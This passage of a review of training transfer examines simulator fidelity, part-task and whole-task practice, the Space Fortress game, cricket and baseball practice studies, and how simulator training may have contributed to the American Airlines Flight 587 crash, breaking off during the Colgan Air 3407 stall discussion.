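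Recent experiments provide little evidence on whether the headset's realism is useful. Somerville and colleagues' students improved after training in virtual reality, but no group practised the same flying on an ordinary screen, so the headset itself may have added nothing. The troubleshooting review included only one augmented-reality trainer, which drew animated tools over the view of an armoured vehicle. All three groups that used it showed high transfer, but they had only 16 members in total, and again no group used a plainer version.

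### Which features to keep

It makes sense for novices to start with the simplest device that keeps the right cues, decisions and responses. A pilot learning to start the engines needs switches and dials in the right places, but no outside view or motion. The US Air Force trained crews of its Pave Low helicopters this way. They had to master each task on the simplest device that could teach it before combining the tasks in a full simulator. The new course replaced 18 training flights with 12 simulator sessions and 3 flights. A device is too simple even for novices if it leaves out something they must learn to recognise, such as the look of a worn part.

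A simulator for experts needs to reproduce whatever makes the real decision difficult. In an emergency exercise, that means presenting all the warnings, including misleading ones, keeping the workload normal, and not announcing what is about to fail. In an exercise for several helicopter crews who can all fly well, Stewart and colleagues would spend the money on realistic radio and data links and accept less realistic flying.

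The hardest case is a cue for action that the simulator reproduces badly. Sometimes a cheap substitute gives enough information. After an engine failure, a small jolt from the seat seems to alert a pilot about as well as a moving platform does. But the substitute must be timely. In a laboratory task that Zaal and colleagues describe, people learned to control the roll of a simulated aircraft. Those who trained with motion that lagged the picture by 80 or 200 milliseconds later did better than those who trained without motion. With a lag of 300 milliseconds, the advantage disappeared.

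Some simulators can't reproduce a sensation that pilots need to practise resisting. In a long, gentle turn the inner ear stops registering the movement, so levelling the wings feels like turning the other way. Pilots who trust that feeling may steer back into the original turn, and some have lost control and crashed. The motion platforms in airline simulators can't produce the feeling because it takes sustained motion, and more realistic scenery won't help. Pilots can learn the rule "trust the instruments" in any simulator, but in these they can't practise obeying it against a strong false feeling. The designer has to find another machine or an aircraft for that part of the training, and should tell instructors that the simulator doesn't cover it.

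## Practising the whole task or its parts

The Pave Low helicopter crews learned their tasks one at a time before combining them in a full simulator. Part-task training like this means practising components of a task before the whole or instead of it. Instructors use it when the whole task is too hard or dangerous for a beginner, or when a cheap device can teach some of it. But people who spend the same hours on the whole task are often better at it, and the success of part-task training depends heavily on how the designer divides the task.

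### Three ways to reduce a task

Wightman and Lintern described three methods in a 1985 review. Segmentation divides a task into parts that are performed one after another, such as the steps of a surgical operation. Fractionation divides it into parts that one person would normally perform at the same time. For example, a student pilot might control the heading while the instructor controls the altitude, and then they swap. Simplification keeps all the parts but makes them easier, as when a student pilot practises landing in still air before trying it in a crosswind.

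Segmentation has the best record among part-task methods. *Analysis of Part-Task Training Using the Backward-Transfer Technique* (Goettl and Shute, 1996) describes an experiment in which trainees practised simulated aircraft carrier landings, starting 2,000 feet from touchdown, then 4,000 and finally 6,000. They later landed better than trainees who had spent the same amount of practice on the whole approach. This method of starting with the last stage and adding earlier ones, called backward chaining, also beat whole-task practice for an attack on a ground target. One plausible reason is that beginners who start far out make so many errors on the way that they rarely get to practise the last few seconds from a good position.

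Practising a simplified version of a task usually helps, but less than practising the task itself. Briggs and Naylor trained students to track a target with easy controls and then gave them controls that responded in a more complex way. Practice with the easy controls transferred, but not as well as the same amount of practice with the harder ones.

### What separate practice leaves out

Fractionation can fail because coordinating the parts is a skill too. When a pilot banks to turn, the wings provide less upward lift, so the aircraft sinks unless the pilot also pulls back on the controls. A student who has practised headings and altitudes separately has never had to make that correction.

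Parts can also compete for attention without affecting each other physically. A driver looking for a street name has to keep glancing back at the road, and someone who practises steering and reading signs on different days doesn't learn when to glance. McDermott, Carolan and colleagues (2013) point out in *Transferring from the Simulator to a Live Robotic Environment* that researchers have studied this kind of task much less than tasks whose parts interact.

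In 1963 Naylor and Briggs proposed that the choice between practising a whole task and practising its parts depends on the task's complexity and organisation. Complexity is how demanding each part is by itself, and organisation is how strongly the parts depend on one another. They expected rising complexity to favour whole-task practice in highly organised tasks and part practice in loosely organised ones. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor reason to split a task, because the parts of a hard task may depend heavily on one another.

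### What 37 transfer studies found

Wickens, Hutchins, Carolan and Cumming (2013) combined 37 transfer studies of part-task training and increasing-difficulty training. *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance* (Plott, McDermott and colleagues, 2014) defines increasing-difficulty training as starting trainees on an easy version of the task and working up to the difficulty of the real one. The difficulty can rise on a fixed schedule or adapt to how well each trainee is doing.

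Wickens and colleagues measured effects in two ways. One was the ratio of the trained group's performance on the final task to the control group's, where 1 means no difference. The other was Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. The part-task comparisons covered tasks as varied as simulated driving, Morse code and preparing legal presentations. The control groups had practised the whole task, so when Wickens and colleagues report "negative transfer", they mean that practising the parts was worse than practising the whole, not that it was worse than no practice.

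Part-task training was less effective than whole-task training on average because it worked worse for tasks whose parts are performed at the same time. The disadvantage was large when trainees never combined the parts during training, and smaller when they had some chance to practise dividing their attention. For tasks whose parts are performed in sequence, the two methods were about equally effective. *Training principles to advance expertise* (Healy, Kole and Bourne, 2014) recommends part-task training for sequential tasks and advises against it for simultaneous ones. The results support the advice on simultaneous tasks, but the recommendation for sequential tasks is slightly too strong. Since the two methods are about equally effective there on average, splitting a sequential task is justified only if it saves money, reduces danger or helps trainees who are stuck.

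Increasing the difficulty in steps worked only when the steps adapted to the trainee. A fixed schedule moves some people on before they are ready and keeps others on a version they have already mastered. Experienced learners gained less from both methods than beginners did, or lost more. Wickens and colleagues explain this with cognitive load theory, the idea that people learn poorly when a task takes up all their working memory. An easier version frees some working memory for a beginner, but an experienced learner doesn't need the help and misses practice at the real task.

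According to McDermott and colleagues, who worked on the same US Army project, none of the part-task experiments trained people in a simulator and then tested them in a more realistic setting. This limits how useful the studies are to anyone buying a simulator.

### From a simulated robot to a real one

McDermott and colleagues ran such an experiment with 39 volunteers. The task was to drive a small robot vehicle by remote control through a model city while looking for other vehicles and classifying each as friendly, enemy or neutral. Driving and looking compete for attention but don't otherwise interact.

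In the simulator, some volunteers practised driving, spotting and classifying separately. For spotting, they watched a video and pressed a button, which separates seeing from acting, a separation that sports researchers distrust. Others practised the whole task from the start, and a third group practised the parts and then the whole. A week later they all drove a real radio-controlled car fitted with cameras, using a different hand controller. To pass, they had to complete a run within five and a half minutes without a collision, a wrong turn or a mistake about any vehicle. Before the test that day, one group had extra practice on the separate parts, using the real car for driving and its pictures for spotting and classifying.

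| Practice before the live runs | Collisions on first live run | Live runs needed to pass | Minutes using the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts in simulator | 9.1 | 4.1 | 15.0 |
| Parts, then whole, in simulator | 4.0 | 5.3 | 16.9 |
| Whole in simulator | 4.6 | 3.4 | 10.9 |
| Parts in simulator, then parts with real robot | 2.0 | 2.4 | 7.8 |

The last two columns cover only the 29 people who passed. Those who practised only the whole task in the simulator did better on all three measures in the table than those who practised only its parts. They also spent less time in the simulator, 24 minutes compared with 35. But they were slower on average in a final search of a new city without a set route, taking 282 seconds compared with 247. The differences on the live robot were not statistically significant, so the experiment only slightly supports whole-task practice.

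The extra practice with the real robot looks more impressive. McDermott and colleagues suggest that it let people get used to the new controls, so that they could concentrate on dividing their attention during the live runs. But the group that got it was also the only one to practise at all that day before its first run, and no group spent the same time warming up on the whole task. McDermott and colleagues treat the extra practice as equivalent to about three live runs. Added to the 2.4 runs the group needed, that makes about 5.4, more than the 4.1 needed by people who had practised only the parts in the simulator.

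The extra 13.8 minutes of practice saved 8.8 minutes of live runs compared with that group, which gives a transfer effectiveness ratio of 0.64. McDermott and colleagues also give a ratio of 5.45, which counts only the 1.6 minutes of extra practice that used the robot itself. The higher ratio is relevant if robot time is expensive and the trainee's time costs little. Neither ratio measures how much the simulator helped, because nobody learned on the real robot without it.

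### Space Fortress

Psychologists built the video game Space Fortress in the 1980s to study how people learn a complex skill. *Transfer between training of part-tasks in complex skill training* (Roessingh, Kappers and Koenderink, 2002) describes it in detail. The player steers a ship around a fortress that turns to follow the ship and shoots at it. The ship has no brakes and keeps moving in the same direction until the player turns it and fires its engine. To destroy the fortress, the player has to hit it ten times, at least a quarter of a second apart, and then fire two shots closer together than that.

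Meanwhile, mines appear and chase the ship, and shots at the fortress have no effect while a mine is on the screen. Each mine comes with a letter. If the letter is one of three the player memorised beforehand, the player has to press a button twice, 250 to 400 milliseconds apart, before shooting the mine. Missiles also run out, but the player can get more by watching a stream of symbols and pressing another button when a dollar sign appears for the second time in a row.

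Mané, Adams and Donchin found in 1989 that people who first practised parts of the game did better throughout their later practice on the whole game, even though the game's demands all occur at once. They had chosen the parts through a careful analysis of the game, and Wightman and Lintern had concluded that fractionation works better than whole-task practice only when designers divide the task systematically. The part practice was in addition to the whole-game practice, which could explain some of the advantage, although Lintern found no significant difference in training times.

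The same year, Gopher, Weil and Siegel developed a method in which trainees always play the full game but concentrate on controlling the ship in one period, the mines in another and the bonuses in a third. The game suits this method because it keeps separate scores. *Parietal plasticity after training with a complex video game* lists four of them, those for destroying the fortress, keeping the ship's speed within limits, staying inside the permitted area, and dealing with mines quickly and accurately. As the emphasis shifts, trainees can see how much attention each part needs and what happens to the parts they neglect.

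Researchers call this variable-priority training, and it was one of the successful methods in the Wickens meta-analysis. It can also follow part practice. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Training Gains Is Moderated by Training Strategy* describes a programme in which the first five sessions mixed practice on parts with shifts of emphasis in the full game, and the next ten used only the shifts. Every session began and ended with three games in which players gave all the parts equal weight, so they regularly practised the task they were meant to learn.

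The game became famous because it seemed to help people fly. Gopher, Weil and Bareket (1994), in *Transfer of skill from a computer game trainer to flight*, gave two groups of Israeli Air Force cadets 10 hours each on the game. One group trained on the specific skills of the game, while the other received training meant to improve how they managed their attention under heavy demands. In later test flights, both groups scored significantly higher than a matched group of cadets who had not played, and the air force added the game to its regular training.

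This is stronger evidence than most of the studies above because the cadets were tested in real flight. The game looks nothing like a cockpit, so any benefit must come from its cognitive fidelity or from something unrelated to its content. Gopher and colleagues attribute the benefit to better control of attention, but the group that trained on game-specific skills also beat the cadets who had not played. The comparison group played no other game during those 10 hours, so the players could also have benefited from extra encouragement or confidence.

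In a US Army study by Hart and Battiste (1992), helicopter pilots who trained on Space Fortress outperformed pilots who trained on a helicopter flight game, even though the helicopter game looked more like their job. Because both groups played a game, the benefit is less likely to have come simply from playing one. The study doesn't establish which part of Space Fortress helped, and a different helicopter game might have worked better.

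### Deciding when to split, where to cut and when to return

The evidence favours starting with the whole task if trainees can attempt it safely and make progress. Splitting the task makes sense when the whole is dangerous, when it costs far more than practising a part, or when it overloads beginners so much that they learn nothing. In the carrier-landing experiment, high-aptitude trainees overcame the early disadvantage of practising the whole approach, but low-aptitude trainees did not. An instructor may therefore need to split the task for only some trainees.

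The safest way to divide a task is into stages that follow one another. If two parts happen together and one affects the other, as with turning and holding altitude, it is better to practise them together, starting with easier versions of both and raising the difficulty as the trainee improves. If the parts only compete for attention, short separate practice can help with an unfamiliar control or a hard recognition task, but trainees still have to learn to combine the parts.

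Designers can also test which parts deserve separate practice. Goettl and Shute trained people on a whole flying task in a desktop simulator, then tested them on parts such as rolling the aircraft or flying through a gate. If the trainees did better on a part than beginners, they had probably learned it from the whole task. They did better on only some of the parts. In the first experiment, people who practised all the parts ended up worse at the whole task than people who had practised the whole task. In the second, practising only the parts on which trainees had outperformed beginners worked as well as practising the whole task.

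The method won't always find such parts. When Salthouse and Prill trained people to judge where two moving objects' paths would cross, their subjects got better at the whole task without getting better at its components. The more skilled people had a better strategy for using the components, which they could only have practised on the whole task.

Psychologists disagree about when learners should return to the whole task. Anderson's account of skill as if-then rules implies that people should see the whole task early, so that the rules they form will fit it. Schneider and Detweiler argued for waiting until performance on the parts is stable, and a 1990 experiment by Carlson, Khoo and Elliot supported them. A reasonable compromise is to try the whole task briefly at the start and then practise the parts.

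Roessingh and colleagues tried to calculate how long the part practice should last. They assumed that a player's speed at destroying fortresses rises in a straight line with practice on the whole game, at a rate *a*, and that each session on a part raises that rate by *b*. With *T* sessions in total and *p* of them on the part, the speed at the end is

(*a* + *bp*)(*T* − *p*),

plus a constant for any immediate head start. More part practice makes the later learning faster but leaves less time for it. The best balance is

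*p* = ½(*T* − *a*/*b*),

which is always less than half the total. If the part helps too little, so that *a*/*b* exceeds *T*, the best amount is none.

In the experiment, six students played the whole game for 16 hours, and six others spent some of that time on a version without mines or extra missiles. The estimates were *a* = 7.3 and *b* = 5.2, which gave 11.3 of the 24 sessions, or 47 percent, as the best amount of part practice. This figure is based on very little data, since only two students had each amount of part practice and nobody had an amount close to 47 percent. The limit of one half also follows from the straight-line assumptions, so it is a reasonable ceiling for planning but not an established law.

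An instructor can watch for when more work on a part stops improving attempts at the whole task. Trainees needn't master every part before combining them, since they can add each new part to those they already know. Once they are practising the whole task, the instructor can keep shifting the emphasis between its parts, and can return briefly to a single part if it still causes trouble or if the equipment changes.

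## Keeping perception and action together in sports practice

Dividing a task into parts can separate what trainees see from what they do about it, as the video practice in the robot experiment did. Many sports researchers think such practice loses much of its value, because athletes have to learn to coordinate their movements with what they see. The researchers have good evidence that athletes move differently when practice lacks the cues of a match, but much less evidence about how that practice affects their play.

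### Representative design

The idea began as a criticism of psychology experiments. Psychologists try to choose participants who represent the people they want to draw conclusions about. In the 1950s Egon Brunswik argued that they should take at least as much care in choosing situations. An experiment has representative design if its conditions represent the setting to which the researchers want to apply the results. (Sports scientists often call this "ecological validity", but Brunswik used that term for how well a single cue predicts the thing it points to.)

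Brunswik thought that people rely on several imperfect cues at once. A tennis player's shoulders, for instance, help an opponent predict where the ball will go, but not with certainty. An experimenter who removes most of the cues, or makes one of them perfectly reliable, gives people a different problem to solve.

In *Representative Learning Design and Functionality of Research and Practice in Sport*, Pinder, Davids and colleagues (2011) extended the idea from experiments to training. They argue that a practice task should contain the information athletes use in competition and let them respond to it as they would in play. They criticise a football test in which players pass to targets on benches in a gymnasium and shoot past a plywood goalkeeper. Only the player and the ball move, so players don't have to judge a teammate's run or notice which way the goalkeeper is leaning.

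The response matters because of perception-action coupling, the link between what athletes perceive and how they move. Athletes act on information that their own actions change. A batter who steps towards the ball meets it sooner and sees it from a new position, and so has to adjust the swing. Lintern's account of landing an aircraft depends on the same link. When someone watches a video and calls out an answer, the answer doesn't change what they see. In an experiment that Pinder and colleagues describe, football goalkeepers facing penalties directed their gaze and moved differently when they only had to respond in words or mime a save than when they had to stop a real ball.

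### Batting against a bowling machine

In cricket, the bowler runs up, leaps into a final stride and releases the ball, which usually bounces once before it reaches the batter. Against medium or fast bowling, the batter has about 0.7 seconds to choose a shot and start it. Before the ball is released, skilled batters therefore use the bowler's run-up, leap, final stride and limb positions to help predict when it will leave the hand, which direction it will take and where it will bounce.

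Coaches use bowling machines because young bowlers who bowl too much get injured. A machine removes all the cues a batter gets from a bowler and supplies others. The operator holds up the ball and lowers it into the machine, and it shoots out about a second later with a noise that helps the batter time it.

Pinder, Renshaw and Davids (2009), in *Information-movement coupling in developing cricketers under changing ecological practice constraints*, filmed 12 batters, aged 15 or 16 on average, facing four young bowlers and a machine. They set the machine to the bowlers' average speed, 28 metres per second, and varied where the ball bounced so that batters couldn't prepare a particular shot. They analysed 288 shots, half of them defensive and half attacking drives, at 100 frames per second.

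The ball took 0.64 seconds to reach the bat. On defensive shots, the batters began their backswing 0.06 seconds after release against the bowlers and 0.15 seconds after against the machine. Against the machine, they also moved the front foot later, took a shorter stride (71 centimetres compared with 76) and didn't raise the bat as high.

A second paper, *Manipulating informational constraints shapes movement reorganization in interceptive actions* (Pinder, Davids and colleagues, 2011), seems to report on the same 12 batters, since their ages, their experience and the bowling speeds all match. It adds a third condition, in which the batters played their shots at a nearly life-size film of the bowlers, with no real ball.

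| | Live bowler | Machine | Film of bowler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowler's movements before release | Yes | No | Yes, on a flat screen |
| Real ball to hit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Start of backswing after release | About 0.06 s | About 0.14 s | About 0.06 s |
| Top bat speed, drive | 11.4 m/s | 10.6 m/s | 10.3 m/s |
| Top bat speed, defensive shot | 7.4 m/s | 7.3 m/s | 5.3 m/s |

The film helps explain the delay, because the batters started on time when they could see a bowler, even on a screen. But with no ball to hit, they began the downswing too early, and on drives the bat reached top speed only after it should have hit the ball. Against the machine they had a ball to hit, but they started late and hit it less cleanly than the bowlers' deliveries.

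Both papers treat repeated shots by one batter as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Still, almost every batter in the 2009 analysis individually showed the timing differences, so the delay is probably real.

Earlier studies had suggested that only experts can read a bowler's movements. Pinder and colleagues argue that these juniors must have read them too, because they began moving 0.06 seconds after release and a visual reaction takes about 0.2 seconds. But the movement at 0.06 seconds was the backswing, which a batter can start before choosing a shot. The step forward is a better sign of a decision, and it began between 0.13 and 0.17 seconds after release. This is still faster than a typical reaction, but by a smaller margin, so it is weaker evidence that the juniors read the bowler's movements.

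Not every group of batters shows the delay. In 2007 Renshaw and colleagues found that four higher-skilled batters started their backswing earlier against a machine (0.02 seconds after release) than against a bowler (0.12 seconds). Pinder and colleagues suspect that these batters had learned through long experience to time their swing from the machine's own cues.

Peploe, King and Harland (2014), in *The effects of different delivery methods on the movement kinematics*, tested ten batsmen from England's squads and found no significant difference in the timing of the swing between facing a bowling machine and facing bowlers. The batsmen swung more slowly against the machine, at 18.9 metres per second compared with 20.4. But the machine also bowled faster than the bowlers and bounced the ball in roughly the same place every time. Peploe and colleagues suggest that the batsmen made less effort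 because they could predict the ball. A machine therefore seems to change how people bat at every level, but the change in timing depends on their experience and how predictable the balls are.

None of these experiments trained one group on a machine and another against bowlers and then compared them in matches, so none measured transfer. A batter who starts late against a machine may start on time as soon as he faces a bowler, just as the airline pilots who had trained without motion used the jolt of a failing engine the first time they felt it. The results give good reason to suspect that machine practice teaches batters little about reading a bowler, but they don't establish that it makes anyone worse at batting.

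### Saying, pressing and moving

Researchers who test athletes' decisions often ask them to say or write what they would do, or to press a button. *Expertise effects on decision-making in sport are constrained by requisite response behaviours* (Travassos, Araujo and colleagues, 2013) combined 111 comparisons of experts and non-experts, with 882 participants. Experts and non-experts differed more clearly when they had to perform the real sporting action, and when they did so in the real setting.

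The result may mean that part of an expert's decision-making skill appears only when the expert moves. But the measures that Travassos and colleagues combined included the speed and accuracy of movement, and experts would do better on those even if their decisions were no better. The result is a reason for caution when judging players by a quiz. It is weaker evidence about training, since a quiz that underrates experts might still teach beginners something.

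### Simplified practice that seemed to work

The best evidence that a crude imitation can improve real play comes from Gray's (2017) *Transfer of Training from Virtual to Real Baseball Batting*, which randomly assigned 80 high-school players to four groups of 20. Three groups did two extra 45-minute sessions a week for six weeks, and the fourth did only its usual training. In the virtual sessions, players swung a real bat fitted with a sensor at a ball projected on a screen about two metres wide. The picture had no binocular depth and didn't include the bat, and the ball vanished about a metre and a half before it reached the player.

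One virtual group had ordinary batting practice, with ten pitches of each type in a row, all down the middle. Another group did the same with real balls from a pitching machine. For the adaptive virtual group, the computer mixed the pitch types. Each hit made the next pitch of that type two miles per hour faster, and each failure made it two miles per hour slower, until the program reached a speed the player could only just cope with. It then adjusted the height of the pitches in the same way, followed by their sideways position.

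| Extra practice | Gain in hits on the field, in standard deviations | Played above high-school level within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive virtual | 1.9 | 8 of 20 |
| Ordinary virtual | 0.8 | 1 of 20 |
| Pitching machine | 0.8 | 3 of 20 |
| None | 0.4 | 1 of 20 |

The adaptive group improved most on the field test, in which a pitching machine threw real balls. In the next season's league games, its players also reached base significantly more often than those who had done ordinary virtual practice or no extra practice. Their lead over the pitching-machine group was about 0.7 standard deviations, which fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The five-year gap of eight players to three is striking but could easily be chance.

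The data show a clear difference only between adaptive practice and the other conditions. In the table, the ordinary virtual practice group's average gain was about as large as the pitching-machine group's. Gray nonetheless concludes that ordinary virtual practice transferred poorly, because that group's gain on the field was not significant.

The study can't show that virtual practice is better than real practice, because no group had adaptive practice with real balls. Gray left that group out because changing the speed and type of every pitch on a field is impractical. Some of the benefit probably came from mixed and varied practice, which has also helped people learn arm movements and beanbag throws. Batters also saw a pitcher on the screen, but not when they faced the pitching machine.

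Gray's experiment is stronger evidence against the need for physical fidelity than against representative design. The players watched a pitcher, judged a moving ball and swung a bat at it, and the adaptive group faced more game-like variety than the group that hit real balls.

Less complete imitations have also helped. In a 2011 experiment that Gray reviews, people practised juggling on a wall display that slowed the balls down but didn't reproduce the real hand movements. Those who combined this with real juggling did no better at normal speed than people who practised only real juggling, but they did better when they had to juggle faster. In a 2015 study, practising darts on a video game improved real throwing, though less than real practice did.

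### How often researchers test real play

Few studies of virtual reality follow athletes into competition as Gray did. Connolly, Alder and colleagues (2025), in *Training decision making in sports using virtual reality*, found 25 studies that used it to train decision making. Only six tested whether the training changed real-world behaviour, and many of the 25 asked athletes for simple responses unlike those in their sport.

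Liu, Hanafi and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of virtual reality training on racket sports performance*, combined six controlled trials with 401 tennis and table tennis players. Those who trained in virtual reality did 0.78 standard deviations better on average, but Liu and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.01 to 1.57. Only one trial, with 23 players, used a rating based on competitive results, and its effect of 0.81 had a margin of error that included zero. The others used skill tests or measured balance or reaction time. *Virtual Reality Sensing Technologies in Student Soccer Training* (2026) found the same gap in football research, where few studies assessed full matches.

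### Is "representative" a circular idea?

Representative design is open to the same charge of circularity as Thorndike's identical elements if a practice task counts as representative only once it has transferred. Pinder and colleagues give grounds for this objection when they call for practice to have "action fidelity", a term from flight simulation research that Stoffregen and colleagues had defined as the transfer of performance from the simulator to the real system. Gray's results raise the same problem, because a supporter of representative design can call the adaptive practice representative now that it has worked.

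Everyday descriptions of tasks aren't enough to tell whether learning one will help with another. Walking on a beam and walking on a slack line both seem to need "balance", but Connolly and colleagues cite an experiment in which learning one didn't help with the other.

Researchers can measure cues and actions before they know anything about transfer. For example, they can record when a batter starts to move, how far the foot travels and how fast the bat swings, then compare these measurements between practice and games. Connolly and colleagues use a framework that Hadlow and colleagues published in 2018. With it, researchers assess which perceptual skill the training targets, how closely its stimuli look and behave like those in competition, and how similar the response is. Hadlow and colleagues predict that a closer match will produce more transfer.

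That makes the idea testable, but only if researchers write down their comparison before they run the transfer experiment. The cricket researchers have taken the first step. Their measurements suggest that batters trained only on a machine would be slower to read a new bowler than batters who spent the same time facing bowlers. Nobody knows, though, how a delay of 0.08 seconds in practice affects the number of runs a batter scores. The framework is also partly subjective, since Connolly and colleagues had to use their own judgment to rank the studies on each question.

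### Two checks for a practice task

A designer can first ask which cues are missing when an expert would have to start acting. Later cues cannot replace them, as the batters found when they had to wait for the ball to leave the machine. Looking for cues that exist only in training, such as the operator's hand or a ball that always bounces in the same spot, is equally important because trainees will use them if they help.

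The designer should also ask whether the learner acts or only comments. A trainee doctor who names the right treatment in a seminar has practised recalling it, but hasn't practised noticing, while busy with something else, that a patient is getting worse, or treating that patient in time. Making the movements isn't enough either if they have no effect, as when the batters swung at a film. The learner's action should change what happens next, so that the learner has to notice the change and adjust. Discussion and video can still be useful for teaching learners what to look for, especially when real practice is scarce, but the designer should then plan separate practice in which learners have to act on what they see.

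## Finding and preventing habits that harm real performance

Trainees can learn the wrong action even when they practice acting on what they see. In November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed just after taking off from New York, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. The first officer had swung the rudder from side to side until the tail fin broke off. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that his simulator training might have encouraged him to use the rudder this way.

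### The airline's upset-recovery course

An upset is an unintended, extreme position in flight, such as a bank of more than 45 degrees. American created its course in 1996, when loss of control had become the leading cause of accidents to large airliners and few airline pilots had practised recovering from an upset.

Pilots normally roll an aircraft by turning the control wheel, which moves panels on the wings. The rudder, at the back of the tail fin, swings the nose left or right, and airline pilots mainly need it for crosswind landings and engine failures. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the course booklet told pilots that the rudder becomes the most effective roll control at high angles of attack, when the wing meets the air steeply. The booklet repeated the advice in its notes on wake turbulence, the swirling air behind another aircraft. Instructors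 urged caution, and in a video of one class, the instructor recommended a little rudder and warned that jamming it fully to one side is how to start a spin. But pilots also heard in class that full rudder could be appropriate in some extreme situations.

In the simulator, the instructor told pilots they were taking off behind a heavy jet, sometimes a Boeing 747. After light bumps, the simulated aircraft rolled about 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees the other way. To make sure it rolled that far, the software blocked the pilot's wheel and rudder inputs until the bank reached 50 degrees or 10 seconds had passed. Control then returned gradually over 1.3 seconds. The pilots didn't know about the blocking, and instructors urged them to react quickly.

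Real wake turbulence is much milder for an aircraft as large as Flight 587's Airbus A300. Pilots of large airliners who reported wake encounters between 1988 and 1999 usually estimated a bank of 30 degrees or less, and never more than 60. The blocked controls were just as misleading, because a pilot in the simulator could push a pedal all the way down and see almost no effect. In the aircraft, the same push would swing the nose sharply and throw everyone sideways.

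In 2002, six pilots from the investigation flew the exercise in the airline's simulator. On their first attempt, after the standard briefing, all six turned the wheel fully and used the rudder. They then tried four set methods, from partial wheel with no rudder to full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees with every method, so trainees had no way to discover that large rudder inputs were unnecessary or dangerous.

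### The first officer's inputs

Flight 587 took off behind a Japan Air Lines 747, and the first officer asked the captain whether he was happy with the distance between them. About a minute after lift-off, the aircraft met wake turbulence. Although it was brief and mild, the first officer turned the wheel rapidly back and forth, by up to 37 degrees.

Fifteen seconds later the aircraft met the wake again while banked 23 degrees to the left. Without correction, it would have rolled about 10 degrees further. The first officer turned the wheel 64 degrees to the right, more than he needed, and fully pressed the right rudder pedal, which was unnecessary.

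A rudder rolls an aircraft indirectly. It swings the nose, the aircraft starts to move slightly sideways through the air, and this sideslip makes it roll. This takes time, so an aircraft can keep rolling one way after the pilot has pushed the opposite pedal. The first officer pushed the pedals fully left, right, left and right again. The sideslip was about 4 degrees after the first reversal, 7 degrees about three and a half seconds later, and more than 11 degrees when the fin broke off. By then the load on the fin was about twice the maximum its designers expected in service.

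The whole sequence took less than seven seconds. If the first officer had stopped at any point before the fin failed, the aircraft would have straightened by itself. He probably thought the wake was causing the motion, and the captain, who told him to "hang onto it," seems to have thought so too.

### How far the training was to blame

The NTSB found that the exercise "could have caused the first officer to have an unrealistic and exaggerated view" of wake turbulence, and that he could have learned to use the controls in a way that would produce surprising results in a real aircraft. It attributed the loads that broke the fin to his pedal inputs, and listed the rudder's design and parts of the course as contributing factors.

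The A300-600 had the lightest rudder pedals of the airliners the investigators compared. At 250 knots, a given pedal movement had twice the effect it had at 165 knots. The pedals also stopped sooner at higher speeds. At 240 knots, they moved only about 30 percent as far as they did during the check on the ground, so the first officer may have believed he was using a third of the rudder's power when he was using all of it. Airlines had not taught their A300 pilots about this.

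The board's staff had listed the course first and the rudder second as contributing factors, but a majority of the board's members reversed the order. Carol Carmody, joined by Richard Healing, objected that the rudder had caused no trouble in about 16 million hours until a pilot trained on the course flew the aircraft. Carmody said the majority wanted to give the design more attention because the board had to address the future. If so, we can infer little from the order about which factor had the stronger evidence.

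Airbus and American Airlines also blamed each other. Sobie, in *Upset-recovery programme at the centre of investigation*, reported from the public hearing that Airbus drew attention to the course, while American insisted that its instructors would never have taught such inputs and that the course had saved lives. The pilots' union maintained that the crew had flown as they were taught. In the airline's favour, its classroom advice on rudder concerned high angles of attack, and Flight 587 was not at one.

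American had received warnings. In May 1997, David Tribout, one of its A300 technical pilots, wrote to Airbus that the advice on using rudder in wake turbulence was "inaccurate and potentially dangerous". That August, Airbus, Boeing and the FAA told the airline that it was overemphasising the rudder. Sobie reports that American did not change the course, but the NTSB found that it made small changes, such as adding the word "coordinated" before "rudder" in the booklet and a warning at the end of a video. American changed the simulator exercise only after the crash.

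An earlier flight is the best evidence on where the first officer's habit came from. In 1997, on a Boeing 727, he met wake turbulence and pumped the rudder pedals three times, apparently to their limits. When the captain objected, he insisted that the course had taught him to do this. By then he had attended the classes but had not yet flown the simulator exercise, so the exercise can't have started the habit. He later took the simulator training four times, which may have strengthened it.

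The classes are a more likely origin, since investigators found no example of him using the rudder unusually before he took them. But the captain had never seen another pilot react that way, though the airline taught its other pilots the same course. The use of rudder in wake turbulence also did not originate with the course. In a 1995 survey of 33 upsets, most of which began with a wake encounter, pilots had used the rudder in 11.

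The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter to the FAA, uses the term "negative training" for training that causes negative transfer. One crash can't establish that the exercise had this effect, because there is no comparison with similar pilots who had not flown the exercise. But the exercise paired a familiar cue with a response that was wrong in the aircraft, and Osgood's surface predicts negative transfer under those conditions. The exercise probably made the first officer's reaction worse, but nobody can tell whether he would have reacted safely without it. The airline had good reason to correct the exercise either way.

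### Practising only the start of a stall

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and the smooth flow over it breaks up. The pilot has to lower the nose to restore the flow, usually losing height. For decades, airline pilots practised only the approach to a stall. They slowed down until the first warning, typically a stick shaker that vibrates the control column, then added full power and tried to lose as little height as possible.

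Adding power while trying to hold height can work at the first warning of a stall, while the wing still provides enough lift. In a full stall it makes matters worse, because a pilot trying to save height keeps the nose too high. Extra power may not be available either, since an airliner at high altitude can already be using nearly all its thrust. Examiners who marked pilots on height loss were therefore penalising them for lowering the nose and losing height, the response that would save them in a full stall. Flight Safety Foundation's *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* (2010) quotes Dave Carbaugh, a Boeing chief pilot, as saying that most stall accidents began with enough height for a safe recovery.

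The practice differed from real stalls in other ways too. Pilots usually flew a prepared script at 5,000 to 10,000 feet with the autopilot off. Recent accidents had happened at high altitude or on the approach to landing, and in almost all the events that an FAA and industry group examined, the autopilot was on. (The element of surprise, also missing, is a separate training problem.)

### Colgan Air Flight 3407

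In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) describes how the pilots let their speed fall without noticing, until the stick shaker warned of a stall at 131 knots. The aircraft was not yet close to stalling, because the pilots had set a switch for icy conditions that made the warning come 20 to 22 knots above stall speed instead of the usual 5 to 7.

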